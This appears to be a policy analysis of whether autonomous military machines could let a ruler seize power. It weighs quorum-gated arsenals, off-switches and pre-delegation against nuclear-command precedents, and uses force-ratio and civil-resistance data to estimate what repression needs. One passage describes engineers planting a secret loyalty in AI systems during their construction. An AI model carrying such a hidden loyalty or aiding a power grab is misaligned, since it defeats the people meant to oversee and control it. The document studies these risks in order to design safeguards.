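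The two positions differ mainly over what AI will be able to do. Gunitsky and Schneier assume that AI systems will not run themselves in the foreseeable future, and that a ruler will not find a reliable way to check his engineers. The reply depends on the superhuman AI and capable robots that Davidson and colleagues assume. It also requires that the systems stay loyal through every update, because a fault in that loyalty would affect all of them at once and no engineer would be left to correct it.

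Conditions in late 2026 are much closer to the first set of assumptions. Technicians in Khartiia's platoon soldered components and rebuilt frames, and people had to recover the robot that got stuck in the mud. Software that writes and checks its own code would not do this work, so a force may still need mechanics for some time after it stops needing programmers.

However, a small group is not necessarily a strong check. A ruler can watch 30 people more closely than 450, and pay each of them far more. The engineers might also like the ruler, or fear what his opponents would do to them. Gunitsky and Schneier show that he would still need some people's help, but not that any of them would refuse.

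Human engineers would have to build the first systems capable of replacing them, and the ruler would depend on these engineers most while they did so. He would have to trust their work before he had any independent way to check it. An engineer who wanted to keep some power could use that period to build a secret loyalty into the systems, and the ruler might then dismiss his last human staff without knowing whom his machines obeyed.

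## Whether the gated arsenal can stop the unchecked unit in time

Suppose the ruler has found enough operators and engineers who will obey him, and his 300 machines have surrounded the legislature. The state's other 10,000 machines could probably overwhelm them, but can't be used until a quorum of key-holders approves. This requirement was meant to stop the ruler from using the arsenal, but it also stops anyone else from using it against him unless enough key-holders are alive, free, reachable and willing within a few hours.

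A high quorum makes it hard for the ruler to collect approvals for an unlawful order, and equally hard for his opponents to collect them for a lawful defence. But a ruler with an unchecked unit may only need the arsenal to stay idle, while his opponents need it to act.

### The same problem in nuclear command

Nuclear planners call their version of this problem the always/never dilemma. Arceneaux, a scholar of nuclear command at the University of Colorado, describes it as two demands, that the weapons always launch when ordered and that they never launch without proper authorisation. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than ordinary ones. Measures that help meet one demand often make another harder to meet.

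The U.S. Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) defines both kinds of failure. "Deliberate unauthorized use" includes theft as well as detonation. "Denial of authorized use" is any unauthorized act that would prevent a weapon from working when the proper authority wants it to, which can include making people falsely believe that a critical part is faulty. A ruler who wanted to keep a gated arsenal idle could likewise detain the key-holders or convince them that the machines were unsafe to release.

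The main technical safeguard against unauthorized use is the permissive action link, which *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) describes as a cryptographic combination lock on a nuclear weapon. The weapon will not arm until someone enters the right code, and it disables itself permanently after too many wrong ones. President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962, mainly because the United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries that it did not fully trust.

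The American military strongly opposed the locks at first. Officers resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted and feared that a locked weapon might fail when they needed it. The generals later accepted the locks because locked weapons could be placed nearer the front line without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Even so, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974. Bellovin also repeats a claim that the launch code for missiles based in the United States was eight zeros, which the Air Force has denied. If the claim is true, the locks on those missiles gave almost no protection. An auditor of a gated arsenal would have to test whether the gate stops an order, because an inventory would show only that the gate exists.

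A permissive action link checks that someone has the code, but not why they want to use it or how many people agreed. Designers can require a quorum by splitting the code, for example into nine parts so that any five reproduce it and any four reveal nothing about it. Bellovin advises security designers to find the one path that every use must take and block it. An unchecked unit defeats this approach because it is a second path with no lock.

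The lock also controls the machines much less after their release than before it. War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, published an argument that unauthorized launch is a greater danger after a first limited strike, because fighting a war requires flexibility that conflicts with tight control. Key-holders who release 10,000 machines to save a legislature would face a similar danger if their approval did not limit what the machines may do next or for how long.

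The Soviet Union turned down an American offer of the technology in 1971. Bellovin reports that it preferred "people watching people who watched still other people" and divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer. If all three had to agree, this was a 3-of-3 quorum of rival institutions. Such a quorum is hard to misuse, but any one member can block a decision.

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle (2025) argues in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that requiring a second official to agree would be a weak check because the president appoints the usual candidate, the secretary of defense. She adds that if the second official died, could not be reached or disagreed, the country might be unable to respond to an attack. Every proposal of this kind would also still require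 the president's approval. That requirement makes sense for a weapon aimed at foreign enemies, but it would be useless for an arsenal that may have to act against the president.

The historian Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, considers the worry that an enemy could "game" a group system by eliminating one of the people who must approve. A possible answer is to let one person decide instead in circumstances defined beforehand. He describes a proposal by three members of the Union of Concerned Scientists that would require the president to get consent from the next two people in the line of succession, but would let the president act alone if nobody could reach them within a reasonable time.

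The fallback gives a foreign enemy little reason to kill the other two. But it would encourage a president planning a self-coup to make them unreachable, since he would then have sole control. Any fallback in a gated arsenal therefore has to pass authority to someone other than the ruler.

### The quorum arithmetic

Take a state with nine key-holders, five of whom must approve. Suppose each has a probability of 0.7 of being both reachable and willing to approve a lawful defence, and that each decides independently of the others. If m key-holders are still in place, k must approve and each does so with probability p, the chance of reaching the quorum is

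P = Σ C(m, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(m − i), summed from i = k to i = m,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from m. With all nine in place, P is 0.90. If the ruler detains or dismisses three of them and the rule still requires five approvals, five of the remaining six must agree, and P falls to 0.42. If the rule requires the ruler's own approval, P is zero, however many others agree.

Lowering the quorum to three restores most of the chance of authorization lost to the detentions, because at least three of the six remaining key-holders will approve with probability 0.93. But a lower quorum also makes it easier for a ruler to misuse the arsenal. If each key-holder would approve an unlawful order with probability 0.2, the chance of misuse with all nine in place rises from 0.02 under a quorum of five to 0.26 under a quorum of three.

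| Quorum | Lawful defence approved, nine in place | Lawful defence approved, three removed | Unlawful order approved, nine in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | Over 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| 4 of 9 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| 5 of 9 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.73 | 0.12 | Under 0.01 |

These probabilities are invented, so a legislature cannot use the table to choose a quorum. The table does show that a quorum of five, which looks safe in both directions while everyone is in place, is fragile once a few people are missing. A quorum of four protects somewhat less against misuse but much more against detentions.

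Whether the ruler can fill empty seats matters as much as the quorum. If he dismisses three key-holders and cannot replace them, he also makes it harder to use the arsenal himself, since five of the remaining six would have to approve his unlawful order. If he replaces them with people who will always support him, he needs only two more approvals from the other six, and the chance of misuse rises to 0.34. The chance of a lawful defence stays at 0.42. With a quorum of three, his appointees could release the whole arsenal to him by themselves. A low quorum is therefore much more dangerous where the ruler can fill vacancies alone.

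A rule could instead require a majority of whoever is still free and in office. After three detentions the quorum would fall to four of six, and the chance of a lawful defence would be 0.74. But the ruler chooses whom to detain, so under this rule he could keep removing opponents until his supporters were the majority.

### Shared fear and shared loyalty

The calculations so far assume that key-holders decide independently. In a real crisis they would hear the same news, and each would guess whether the others expected the ruler to win. Suppose that in half of all crises they feel safe and each approves with probability 0.95, while in the other half they are frightened and each approves with probability 0.45. The average approval probability is still 0.7, but the chance of getting at least five approvals out of nine falls from 0.90 to 0.69. If all nine always made the same choice, the chance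 would be 0.7 whatever the quorum.

Shared loyalty weakens the protection against misuse even more. Suppose the key-holders have a one-in-five chance of favouring the ruler as a group. If they do, each approves his unlawful order with probability 0.8; otherwise, each approves it with probability 0.05. The average is the same 0.2 as in the table, but the chance that at least five of the nine approve is about 0.20, roughly ten times the figure for independent key-holders. Key-holders might share such a loyalty if they all came from the ruler's party or owed him their careers.

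Detentions would probably make those who remain less likely to approve a defence, because a ruler would detain his firmest opponents first and the arrests would frighten the rest. If each of the remaining six approves with probability 0.5 instead of 0.7, the chance of a lawful defence falls from 0.42 to 0.11.

Key-holders must also be able to tell a lawful request from an unlawful one. Knight-Boyle points out that American missile crews would have almost no information about why a launch order had come, so they could not judge whether it was lawful and would have to trust their superiors. A key-holder who receives a sudden request is in much the same position. The ruler may tell him that rebels have attacked the legislature and ask him to release the arsenal to protect it, while the legislature asks him to release the arsenal against the ruler. If he can't tell who is telling the truth, he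 may be almost as likely to approve the wrong order as the right one.

Wellerstein notes that a small group may be more effective but is more prone to groupthink, and that in a large group each member may leave the responsibility to the others. Adding more people like those already in the group would therefore do little good. Choosing members from institutions with different leaders and giving them separate sources of information would do more to make their decisions independent.

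### Approval and the clock

The responding share is the part of the arsenal that acts in time. It excludes machines that are approved only after the coup is over, as well as those that are charging, broken or still on their way.

The attempt in South Korea was decided by a vote held two and a half hours after the president's declaration. In a similar period, someone has to notice what is happening, then alert and convince the key-holders. The key-holders have to confirm their identities and decide before the machines can start up and travel. Davidson and colleagues list several reasons why other forces may fail to intervene in a coup, including inertia and uncertainty about what is happening until it is too late. Both may affect the key-holders, though not the machines. The uncertainty is worst in a self-coup, where the ruler's orders may look lawful at first.

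Suppose that, once released, the arsenal can bring 5 per cent of its machines into action each hour, and that the coup is decided after two and a half hours. If the key-holders approve after an hour and a half, 5 per cent of the machines, or 500, can respond in time. If they take two hours, 2.5 per cent, or 250, can respond. If they take longer than two and a half hours, none can. With three days to respond, the arsenal could bring every machine into action even if the quorum took a whole day to approve.

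Any estimate has to keep the chance of approval separate from the size of the response. If approval has a probability of 0.42 and would bring 500 machines, the ruler's 300 machines have a 0.42 chance of meeting 500 and a 0.58 chance of meeting none. The average response, 210 machines, is smaller than the ruler's force, but it is not one of the possible outcomes.

Nuclear planners have usually accepted a single approver because an incoming missile may leave a president only minutes to decide. A coup usually leaves hours, so speed is a weaker reason to let one person authorize a gated arsenal. A state could reasonably accept a quorum for that arsenal even if it would reject one for nuclear retaliation, provided that it rehearsed the procedure and knew how long approval took.

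### How many machines would match the response

The simplest way to compare two forces that fight is a model that Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published during the First World War. Let A be the number of gated machines in the fight and B the number of unchecked ones. Each gated machine disables opponents at the rate a, and each unchecked machine does so at the rate b. The two sides then shrink according to

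dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight. The sides are evenly matched when aA² = bB², or B = A√(a/b). Under this relation, known as Lanchester's square law, doubling a force's numbers quadruples its strength, while doubling each machine's effectiveness only doubles it.

If 5 per cent of an arsenal of 10,000 gated machines responds, that is 500 machines, and 500 unchecked machines of the same quality would match them. So would 250 that are each four times as effective. If all 10,000 gated machines respond together, matching them takes 10,000 unchecked machines of the same quality, or 5,000 that are each four times as effective.

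In the model, the ruler's unchecked unit of 300 machines would lose to 500 machines of the same quality, and the defenders would have about 400 left. This assumes that the 500 arrive together. If they arrive in five groups of 100, and the unchecked unit destroys each group before the next appears, the unit wins with 200 machines left. An arsenal spread across the country could therefore lose even if it released enough machines to win had they arrived together.

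The square law has a poor record of describing real battles. A well-known 1950s study found that it fitted American losses on Iwo Jima, but later analysts found that none of the basic Lanchester equations fitted daily losses at Kursk or in the Ardennes particularly well. The law is useful for seeing how numbers and quality trade off, but not for predicting who would win.

Lanchester's square law may fit drones especially poorly. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, explains that Lanchester assumed continuous fire in which many small hits add up, as with guns. Drones, like missiles, strike in separate salvos. For these weapons Davis prefers the equations of Wayne Hughes, a naval researcher, who found that a weaker force could destroy a stronger one if it struck first and the defences could not stop enough of the attack. In a coup the unchecked unit moves first. If each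 of its 300 machines disabled one of the gated arsenal's 500 before the arsenal could act, only 200 would be left to respond. The unchecked unit could then need far fewer machines than the square law gives.

Other omissions favour the defenders or leave the result open. Davis argues that cheap drones make any concentrated force easy to find and hit, which would hurt a unit that has to stay around one building. But armies have long used a rule of thumb, which Davis traces to Lanchester, that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. If the gated machines had to retake a building from 300 machines, they would need 900 under that rule, or a responding share of 9 per cent. The model also leaves out supplies, bystanders, human soldiers on either side, and faults that might disable every machine of one design at once. It also assumes that both sides fight to the end, although the people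 directing them may settle much earlier.

### Five designs for releasing or stopping the machines

To keep one person from controlling autonomous weapons, Davidson and colleagues suggest putting small groups of machines under separate commanders, requiring approval from several people, letting a court veto unlawful orders, and installing off-switches. They say they are very uncertain which rules would work best. Another possibility, with a precedent in nuclear command, is to give a commander standing authority to defend the constitution when the key-holders cannot act.

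| Design | Who could trigger a defence | Who could block it | New danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate commanders | Each officer, with his own machines | Each officer, for his own machines only | Every group is a small unchecked unit |
| Group approval | A quorum of key-holders | Enough key-holders to prevent a quorum | The ruler detains or replaces key-holders |
| Court veto | Nobody, since the court can only stop an order | The court | A court loyal to the ruler stops the defence |
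| Off-switch on the unchecked unit | Whoever holds the switch | Whoever controls the holder | An enemy or a mistaken official disables real guards |
| Standing authority | The commander who has it | Whoever can revoke it in time | The commander acts on a false emergency |

Under the design with separate commanders, senior officials could move many machines only through human subordinates, as they do with soldiers. If 100 officers each command 100 machines, five officers who oppose the ruler can send 500 without waiting for a quorum. But three who support him can send 300, as many as he has in his unchecked unit. If each officer had a 5 per cent chance of supporting him, he could expect support from about five, who would command 500 machines between them. The design restores the human check that automation removed, but each officer again has to guess what the others will do.

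Davidson and colleagues suggest that group approval could require more people for larger changes in strategic objectives. More tentatively, they raise a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens, though the weapons could still act at home against foreign invaders or AI systems.

Together these ideas could ease the conflict between stopping the ruler and stopping his opponents. The rules might require three approvals to send gated machines against machines that had no lawful orders, and five for any other use. With the earlier figures, the chance of a lawful defence after three detentions would be 0.93, and the chance of releasing the arsenal for any other purpose would stay at 0.02.

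The 0.26 chance of misuse would then apply to the order against machines. A ruler might use that order to destroy forces resisting him, after declaring that they were the ones without lawful orders. Many armed machines also have people near them, and the software on small platforms is still poor at identifying combatants. Davidson and colleagues warn that a ban on domestic use could have dangerous edge cases, and a fight between machines in the middle of a capital would be one.

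A court with a veto can keep the ruler from using the gated arsenal unlawfully. The veto doesn't restrain machines that need no approval, and it can delay the response to them. If every order has to wait for a ruling, the court adds its own delay to that of the key-holders. If orders take effect unless the court objects, the court adds no delay, but its ruling may come too late to stop an unlawful order.

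American proposals to check nuclear launch orders have run into a related difficulty. Knight-Boyle describes one by Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman that would require the secretary of defense to certify that an order was valid and the attorney general to certify that it was legal, except when the country was under attack. She objects that officials would then have to decide whether the exception applied. In a self-coup, the ruler would want to decide that himself. President Yoon claimed an emergency when he declared martial law in South Korea, and an exception for emergencies would have let him avoid the court.

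Davidson and colleagues describe an off-switch that humans would control remotely, with hard-coded rules so that it would work even if the AI behaved in ways its makers had not expected. Its effect depends on which machines have it. If people independent of the ruler could switch off his 300 machines, the state would not need to win a fight, and neither the responding share nor Lanchester's law would matter much. Suppose nine people could each switch off the machines alone, and each would do so with a probability of 0.7. Even if the ruler detained three of them, the chance that at least one of the others did so would be over 0.99. But a single mistaken or disloyal person could also leave the ministries without their automated guards.

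Whoever holds an off-switch on the gated arsenal can keep 10,000 machines idle. Davidson and colleagues point out that a flawed command structure or a successful hack might let a head of state block military AI systems from intervening, even if it did not let him command them. It would therefore be safer to let one person switch off the unchecked machines but require several people to agree before the gated ones can be switched off.

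The precedent for standing authority is pre-delegation, in which a president gives commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. President Eisenhower approved such instructions in 1957 for cases when there was no time to reach him. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held such authority between his presidency and Gerald Ford's. Its main benefit was that an enemy could not disarm the country by killing its leaders or cutting their communications. It was also cheap, kept the chain of command legal, and let the president make the conditions as narrow as he wished.

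A similar rule for a gated arsenal might let one commander use 500 machines to defend the legislature if the key-holders could not be reached within an hour. Then 5 per cent of the arsenal could respond without any approval. Detaining key-holders would no longer help the ruler, and might lead the commander to use the 500 machines against him.

Feaver and Geers also explain why pre-delegation is dangerous. It has to work when nobody else can be reached, so the commander must already have everything he needs to act. He can't depend on a permissive action link that requires a code from elsewhere. This also lets him give an unauthorized order that looks authorized to everyone below him, which leaves his own integrity as the main safeguard. Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability when they delegate nuclear authority early in a crisis. A commander with 500 machines could similarly make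 a constitutional crisis worse by moving too soon.

Commanders may also read their authority more broadly than the people who granted it. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who led the American bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Instructions written in advance can be wrong for the crisis that comes. One American plan provided, under some conditions, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that the two countries could be treated separately.

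Feaver and Geers think that pre-delegation is easier to justify for defensive weapons, because using them by mistake may do less harm. A legislature could apply the same reasoning by limiting the commander to certain buildings, allowing him to act only against machines, and ending his authority as soon as a quorum could meet. Once he declared that the conditions were met, though, he could still use 500 machines without anyone else's approval, which would make them a larger unchecked unit than the ruler's own. If the ruler could choose the commander, the ruler might control both units.

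## How much force it takes to hold down an unarmed population

If the key-holders do not release the gated arsenal in time, the ruler's 300 machines may control the legislature with no armed opponent nearby. He then has to deal with the public. Some people will gather outside the building, others will stop work, and officials in other towns will decide whether to carry out his orders.

Dispersing one crowd is the easiest task for a ruler who relies on machines, because the people are all in one place and his force can leave once they have gone home. To control the capital, he has to be able to disperse crowds in several districts at once and still keep ministries, stations and markets open the next morning. To rule the country for years, he needs people to pay taxes, obey courts and go to work, even in towns that may go a month without seeing a machine.

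A force that can disperse any single crowd can still be too small to control a country, because crowds can gather in many places at once. Suppose 300 machines are enough to disperse any one crowd, and crowds gather in 30 towns on the same evening. If the ruler sends ten machines to each town, they may be too few everywhere. If he sends all 300 to one town, he has none left to disperse the other 29 crowds.

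### Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants

Military planners have mostly studied the longest of these tasks, using the force ratio. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, collected the ratios from past operations to restore or keep order. He argued that the number of soldiers needed depends on the size of the population and has little to do with the number of guerrillas, because most of the force has to protect the population and cut off any help it might give the guerrillas.

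| Case | Security personnel | Population | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police in the United States, 1990s | – | – | 2.3 |
| UN mission in Cambodia, early 1990s | About 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
| Indian state of Punjab, 1990s | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
| American forces in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
| Malaya under the British, 1952 | Over 111,000 | 5.5 million | 20 |
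| Northern Ireland, for over 25 years | 32,000 | 1.6 million | 20 |

The last two cases gave rise to a popular rule that such operations need at least 20 per 1,000. Quinlivan had claimed much less, calling his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and noting that the forces in them did not always win. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) points out that his conclusions rested on just 13 cases.

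In *Boots on the Ground*, McGrath (2006) found a lower figure. He studied operations he considered successful, including the American occupations of Germany and Japan, the British campaign in Malaya, and peacekeeping in Bosnia and Kosovo. The armies sent there averaged 10.76 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, or 13.26 including the local and other forces working with them. He recommended the second figure to planners. Individual cases ranged from about 6 per 1,000 in Japan to about 25 in Malaya.

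McGrath criticised Quinlivan for including local forces in some counts but not others. McGrath's own figure for Malaya, with local forces included, is higher than Quinlivan's, partly because he uses a smaller population. McGrath chose only successful cases, so his average cannot show that a smaller force would have failed.

In his 2011 article *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman studied 171 campaigns since the First World War, including failed ones. He found that larger forces tended to do somewhat better, but the data did not support 20 counterinsurgents per 1,000 residents, or any other common rule of thumb, as a threshold for success. The US Army included the figure of 20 in its 2006 counterinsurgency manual but left it out of the 2014 edition.

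These studies concern occupations and insurgencies, so none measures the force needed to hold down an unarmed population. A ruler facing unarmed people does not have to protect his forces from ambushes or guard villages against guerrillas, so he should need a smaller force. But an unarmed movement can involve far more people than an insurgency, in more places. The figure of 20 per 1,000 helps show the scale of a long occupation, but a legislature should not treat it as the minimum a ruler would need.

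Ordinary policing takes far fewer people. The five large American cities McGrath examined averaged 4.1 officers per 1,000 residents in the early 2000s, counting a planned increase in Los Angeles, which actually had 2.5. Only some of those officers are on patrol at any time. Los Angeles had about one officer in a basic patrol car for every 10,900 residents. At that rate, a capital of one million would have 92 officers on patrol. The ruler could put 100 of his 300 machines on the streets if a third were available at any time. That would be enough for a city whose residents mostly obey the law voluntarily, which they might not do after a coup.

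### The numbers for a country of 10 million

The table applies these ratios to a country of 10 million people whose capital has one million.

| Force ratio | Where it comes from | Capital | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 per 1,000 | American police | 2,300 | 23,000 |
| 4.1 per 1,000 | Police in large American cities | 4,100 | 41,000 |
| 13.26 per 1,000 | McGrath's average, with local forces | 13,260 | 132,600 |
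| 20 per 1,000 | Malaya and Northern Ireland | 20,000 | 200,000 |

The 300 machines come to 0.3 per 1,000 residents in the capital alone. If the ruler also gained control of the gated arsenal and moved all 10,000 machines to the capital, the ratio would be 10 per 1,000, still below McGrath's average, and the rest of the country would have no machines.

Even if each machine ran nonstop and replaced three soldiers working eight-hour shifts, the force required would fall only from 200,000 to about 67,000, still more than 200 times the size of the ruler's unit. This also assumes that machines can do all of a soldier's work, which they cannot yet do.

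But if the country has police at the American ratio and they stay at work, the ruler already has 23,000 people keeping order, and the machines only have to supply the rest. He may need only a small force that frightens the police into continuing to work for him. The size of the force needed to rule a country therefore depends heavily on whether the existing police and officials cooperate.

A ruler who has just closed a parliament also has little time to win people's cooperation. Quinlivan warned that a force sent to restore order loses credibility unless it quickly controls the capital, so it needs large numbers from the start. He was writing about foreign troops, but the ruler also has to convince people that he is in control.

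### What unarmed movements have achieved

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in their 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*. All had large aims, such as removing a government or ending an occupation. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent.

Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mainly to participation. More people can join a nonviolent campaign, and a large, varied crowd is more likely to include relatives and neighbours of the soldiers sent to stop it. By their count, security forces defected in roughly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns.

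So roughly half succeeded without such defections. Businesses, civil servants or foreign allies may have withdrawn their support instead, and machines would not prevent that. But some rulers may have given in because they feared their soldiers would refuse orders, a fear that a ruler with machines would not have. The data would show no defections in those cases, even though the possibility of them decided the result.

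Chenoweth is also known for the 3.5 per cent rule, the observation that no government in the data had survived once 3.5 per cent of the population took part in a campaign at its peak. In a country of 10 million, that is 350,000 people. In 2020 she reported two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011, and pointed out that most successful campaigns never reached 3.5 per cent. She also cautioned movements against treating the rule as a target that guarantees success, because it describes what happened before people knew about it.

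Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful. In a 2020 article, Chenoweth reported that 65 per cent succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 per cent did after 2010. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent of the population over the same period. She also thought movements relied too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes, and that governments had learned how to divide and outlast them. Rulers were therefore doing better against unarmed opponents while they still depended on human soldiers.

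### Leipzig, Beijing and Iran

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, a city of some 530,000 in communist East Germany. The authorities had assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and a local newspaper had printed a militia commander's threat to use weapons. Some of the militiamen did not report for duty. The district's acting party leader could not get a clear instruction from Berlin. The crowd was much larger than he had expected, so he let it pass, and nobody died. The country's leader, Erich Honecker, resigned nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened within a month of the march.

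By mid-May 1989, up to a million people had joined the protests in Beijing. The government declared martial law on 20 May and sent in troops, but residents blocked the roads and the soldiers, who did not have orders to shoot, withdrew. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the armies near the capital, refused to lead his soldiers against the protesters and later went to prison. On the night of 3 June, a much larger force shot its way to the centre of the city. Estimates of the troops mobilised range from 180,000 to 250,000.

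Protests began in Iran on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces and more than 200 cities. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that security forces had killed people on a large scale in every province and had shot protesters who posed no imminent threat, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN* (2026). The mission could not establish the death toll, which the government puts at 3,117. A separate organisation, Iran Human Rights, has identified more than 4,200 dead and regards that as a minimum, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *أكثر من 4200 قتيل في قمع احتجاجات يناير بإيران*. The organisation found that 3,356 of them died on 8 and 9 January.

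| | Leipzig, October 1989 | Beijing, June 1989 | Iran, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | About 70,000 | Up to 1 million in May | Unknown; over 200 cities |
| Forces | About 8,000 | 180,000–250,000 | No dependable count |
| Force ratio | 15 per 1,000 | About 17–23 per 1,000 | – |
| Orders | No final order to attack | Clear the square, by force if necessary | Not public |
| Obedience | Some militiamen stayed away | A general refused; most troops obeyed | Enough obeyed to kill people in every province |
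| Deaths | None | Several hundred to several thousand | 3,117 by the official count; over 4,200 identified |
| Result | Leader resigned within days | Government kept power | Government kept power |

The force ratios in Leipzig and Beijing were similar, and both were close to those in the occupation studies. The leaders' orders and their forces' willingness to carry them out differed much more. Most of the 8,000 in Leipzig might have obeyed an order to attack, but local officials did not give one, partly because they could not be sure of that.

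Refusal also raised the number of soldiers used in Beijing. After the first attempt failed, the leadership brought in units from many armies, probably in part so that every commander would share responsibility and none could stay neutral. An obedient force would not have needed those extra units, so the figure of 17–23 per 1,000 may be well above what the task required.

The difficulty in Iran was the number of places to control. Iran Human Rights recorded deaths in cities in 30 provinces, and 91 per cent of the deaths with a known date occurred on the same two days. Only a force that already had people across the country could have acted in so many places at once. A unit of 300 machines spread over 200 cities would have one or two in each.

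Killing was also only part of the repression, which took guards, judges and clerks as well as people with rifles. Iranian authorities detained tens of thousands of people and cut off the internet for more than five months, according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026). They executed at least 29 men between March and August after hurried trials. Officials allegedly made some families sign false statements that their dead relatives had worked for the state.

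Iran's government was still in office in September 2026, but that does not show how well the crackdown would have worked on its own. The United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February, and the war may have changed how willing people were to protest.

### What guaranteed obedience would save

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the general argument for expecting automation to help a ruler. Human soldiers and police limit a government in two ways. They can refuse orders, and if the government does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they may overthrow it or let others do so. Replacing them with machines would weaken both limits, and better surveillance might let a state stop unrest before it grew.

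The part about refusal has the most evidence, including the defections in Chenoweth and Stephan's data and the hesitation in Leipzig. The part about predicting unrest is speculation. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how many machines a ruler would need, so their argument cannot show that a small unit would be enough.

Bahrain in 2011 is perhaps the closest precedent for a force with few ties to the people it faces. More than 6 per cent of the population joined the protests at their peak, well above Chenoweth's 3.5 per cent threshold, but the monarchy survived. It had recruited many of its police abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent it about 1,500 soldiers and police. But Bahrain is a very small country with rich allies, and the foreigners supplemented a large local force.

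Guaranteed obedience would help a ruler less if he had to hold a country for years. If he needs 200,000 people at work and a third of his recruits would refuse orders, he has to hire 300,000. Obedient machines would spare him the extra 100,000, but he would still need enough of them to do the work of 200,000 people.

The historical ratios may include little allowance for soldiers refusing orders. British soldiers in Malaya and Northern Ireland seldom disobeyed, yet Britain used about 20 per 1,000 residents in both. It needed that many because it had many places to guard and many people to watch.

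A ruler might instead try to make up for a small force with harsher punishment. Suppose a person values joining a protest at g, expects to lose L if the state punishes him, and puts the probability of punishment at q. He stays home if qL is greater than g. If L quadruples, a quarter of the former probability is enough to deter him. Soldiers might refuse to inflict such a punishment, but machines would not, so on this reasoning a much smaller automated force could keep people at home.

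Danger deters people only if they know about it. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Iran Human Rights collected testimony that many of those who went out on 9 January did not know how many people had died the night before, because the government had cut communications. The blackout made it harder to organise a protest, but it also kept news of the killings from spreading. Deterrence is also limited if machines harm people who stay at home as well as those who protest, because staying at home then no longer protects anyone.

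Critics accused the security forces in Punjab of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, but Quinlivan observed that even this harsh campaign needed a large force because the militants had some popular support. Beijing is better evidence that cruelty can make up for small numbers, because no protest on the scale of 1989 has taken place there since. But China's government also kept a very large party and police force, and most people's incomes rose, so fear was not its only means of staying in power.

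Machines could also reduce the number of people needed without any cruelty. Los Angeles had one police vehicle for every 1.6 officers, while New York had one for every 8.3. McGrath thinks this helps explain why Los Angeles managed with 2.5 officers per 1,000 residents when four other large cities averaged 4.35. If vehicles explained the whole difference, they would have reduced the force by about two-fifths, which is useful but far too small a reduction for 300 machines to replace tens of thousands of people.

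### Strikes, informers and jailers

Poland's communist government suppressed the trade union Solidarity with far fewer than 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 people, but it could not rule for long without the union's cooperation. Solidarity had nearly 10 million members when the government declared martial law in December 1981. About 70,000 soldiers and 30,000 police enforced it in a country of 36 million, or fewer than 3 per 1,000, and they ended the strikes within weeks. But the union kept printing newspapers and collecting money in secret, while the economy did badly. The government negotiated with Solidarity after new strikes in 1988 and lost a partly free election in June 1989.

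Poland's government gave way partly because of strikes and partly because the Soviet Union was no longer willing to rescue it. Still, the government had enough force to clear factories, but for years afterwards it could not make people work well in them.

This protection depends on the ruler needing people's work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state which taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to keep its citizens productive or content. They compare it to states funded by oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens more than other states can. In late 2026, though, people still did most of the work, so strikes could hurt any government.

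Hidden resistance is harder to measure. People can work slowly, falsely report that they have carried out an order, or warn a neighbour before an arrest. A machine in the street cannot detect that a tax official has deliberately lost a file. Kulveit and colleagues note that even basic functions such as collecting taxes rely on most people complying voluntarily. A ruler who has to force every official to work needs someone to watch each of them.

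East Germany shows how many people it can take to hold down an unarmed population. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers in a population of 16.4 million, or about 16 to 17 for every 1,000 people. They did not prevent the march in Leipzig. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but that knowledge was of little use once the authorities were unwilling to act on it.

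AI might replace many of those informers. In the essay *Ukraine Changed How I Think About Civil War* (September 2026), Barbara Walter, a political scientist who studies civil wars, expects governments to combine facial recognition with phone data, financial records and social networks to identify members and supporters of a resistance movement. She argues that governments facing a rebellion have always struggled to find their opponents and to find people willing to kill them, and that the new technology could make both easier. A dictator would need only a few willing people even if the weapons were not fully autonomous, as long as machines did nearly everything except authorise the attack.

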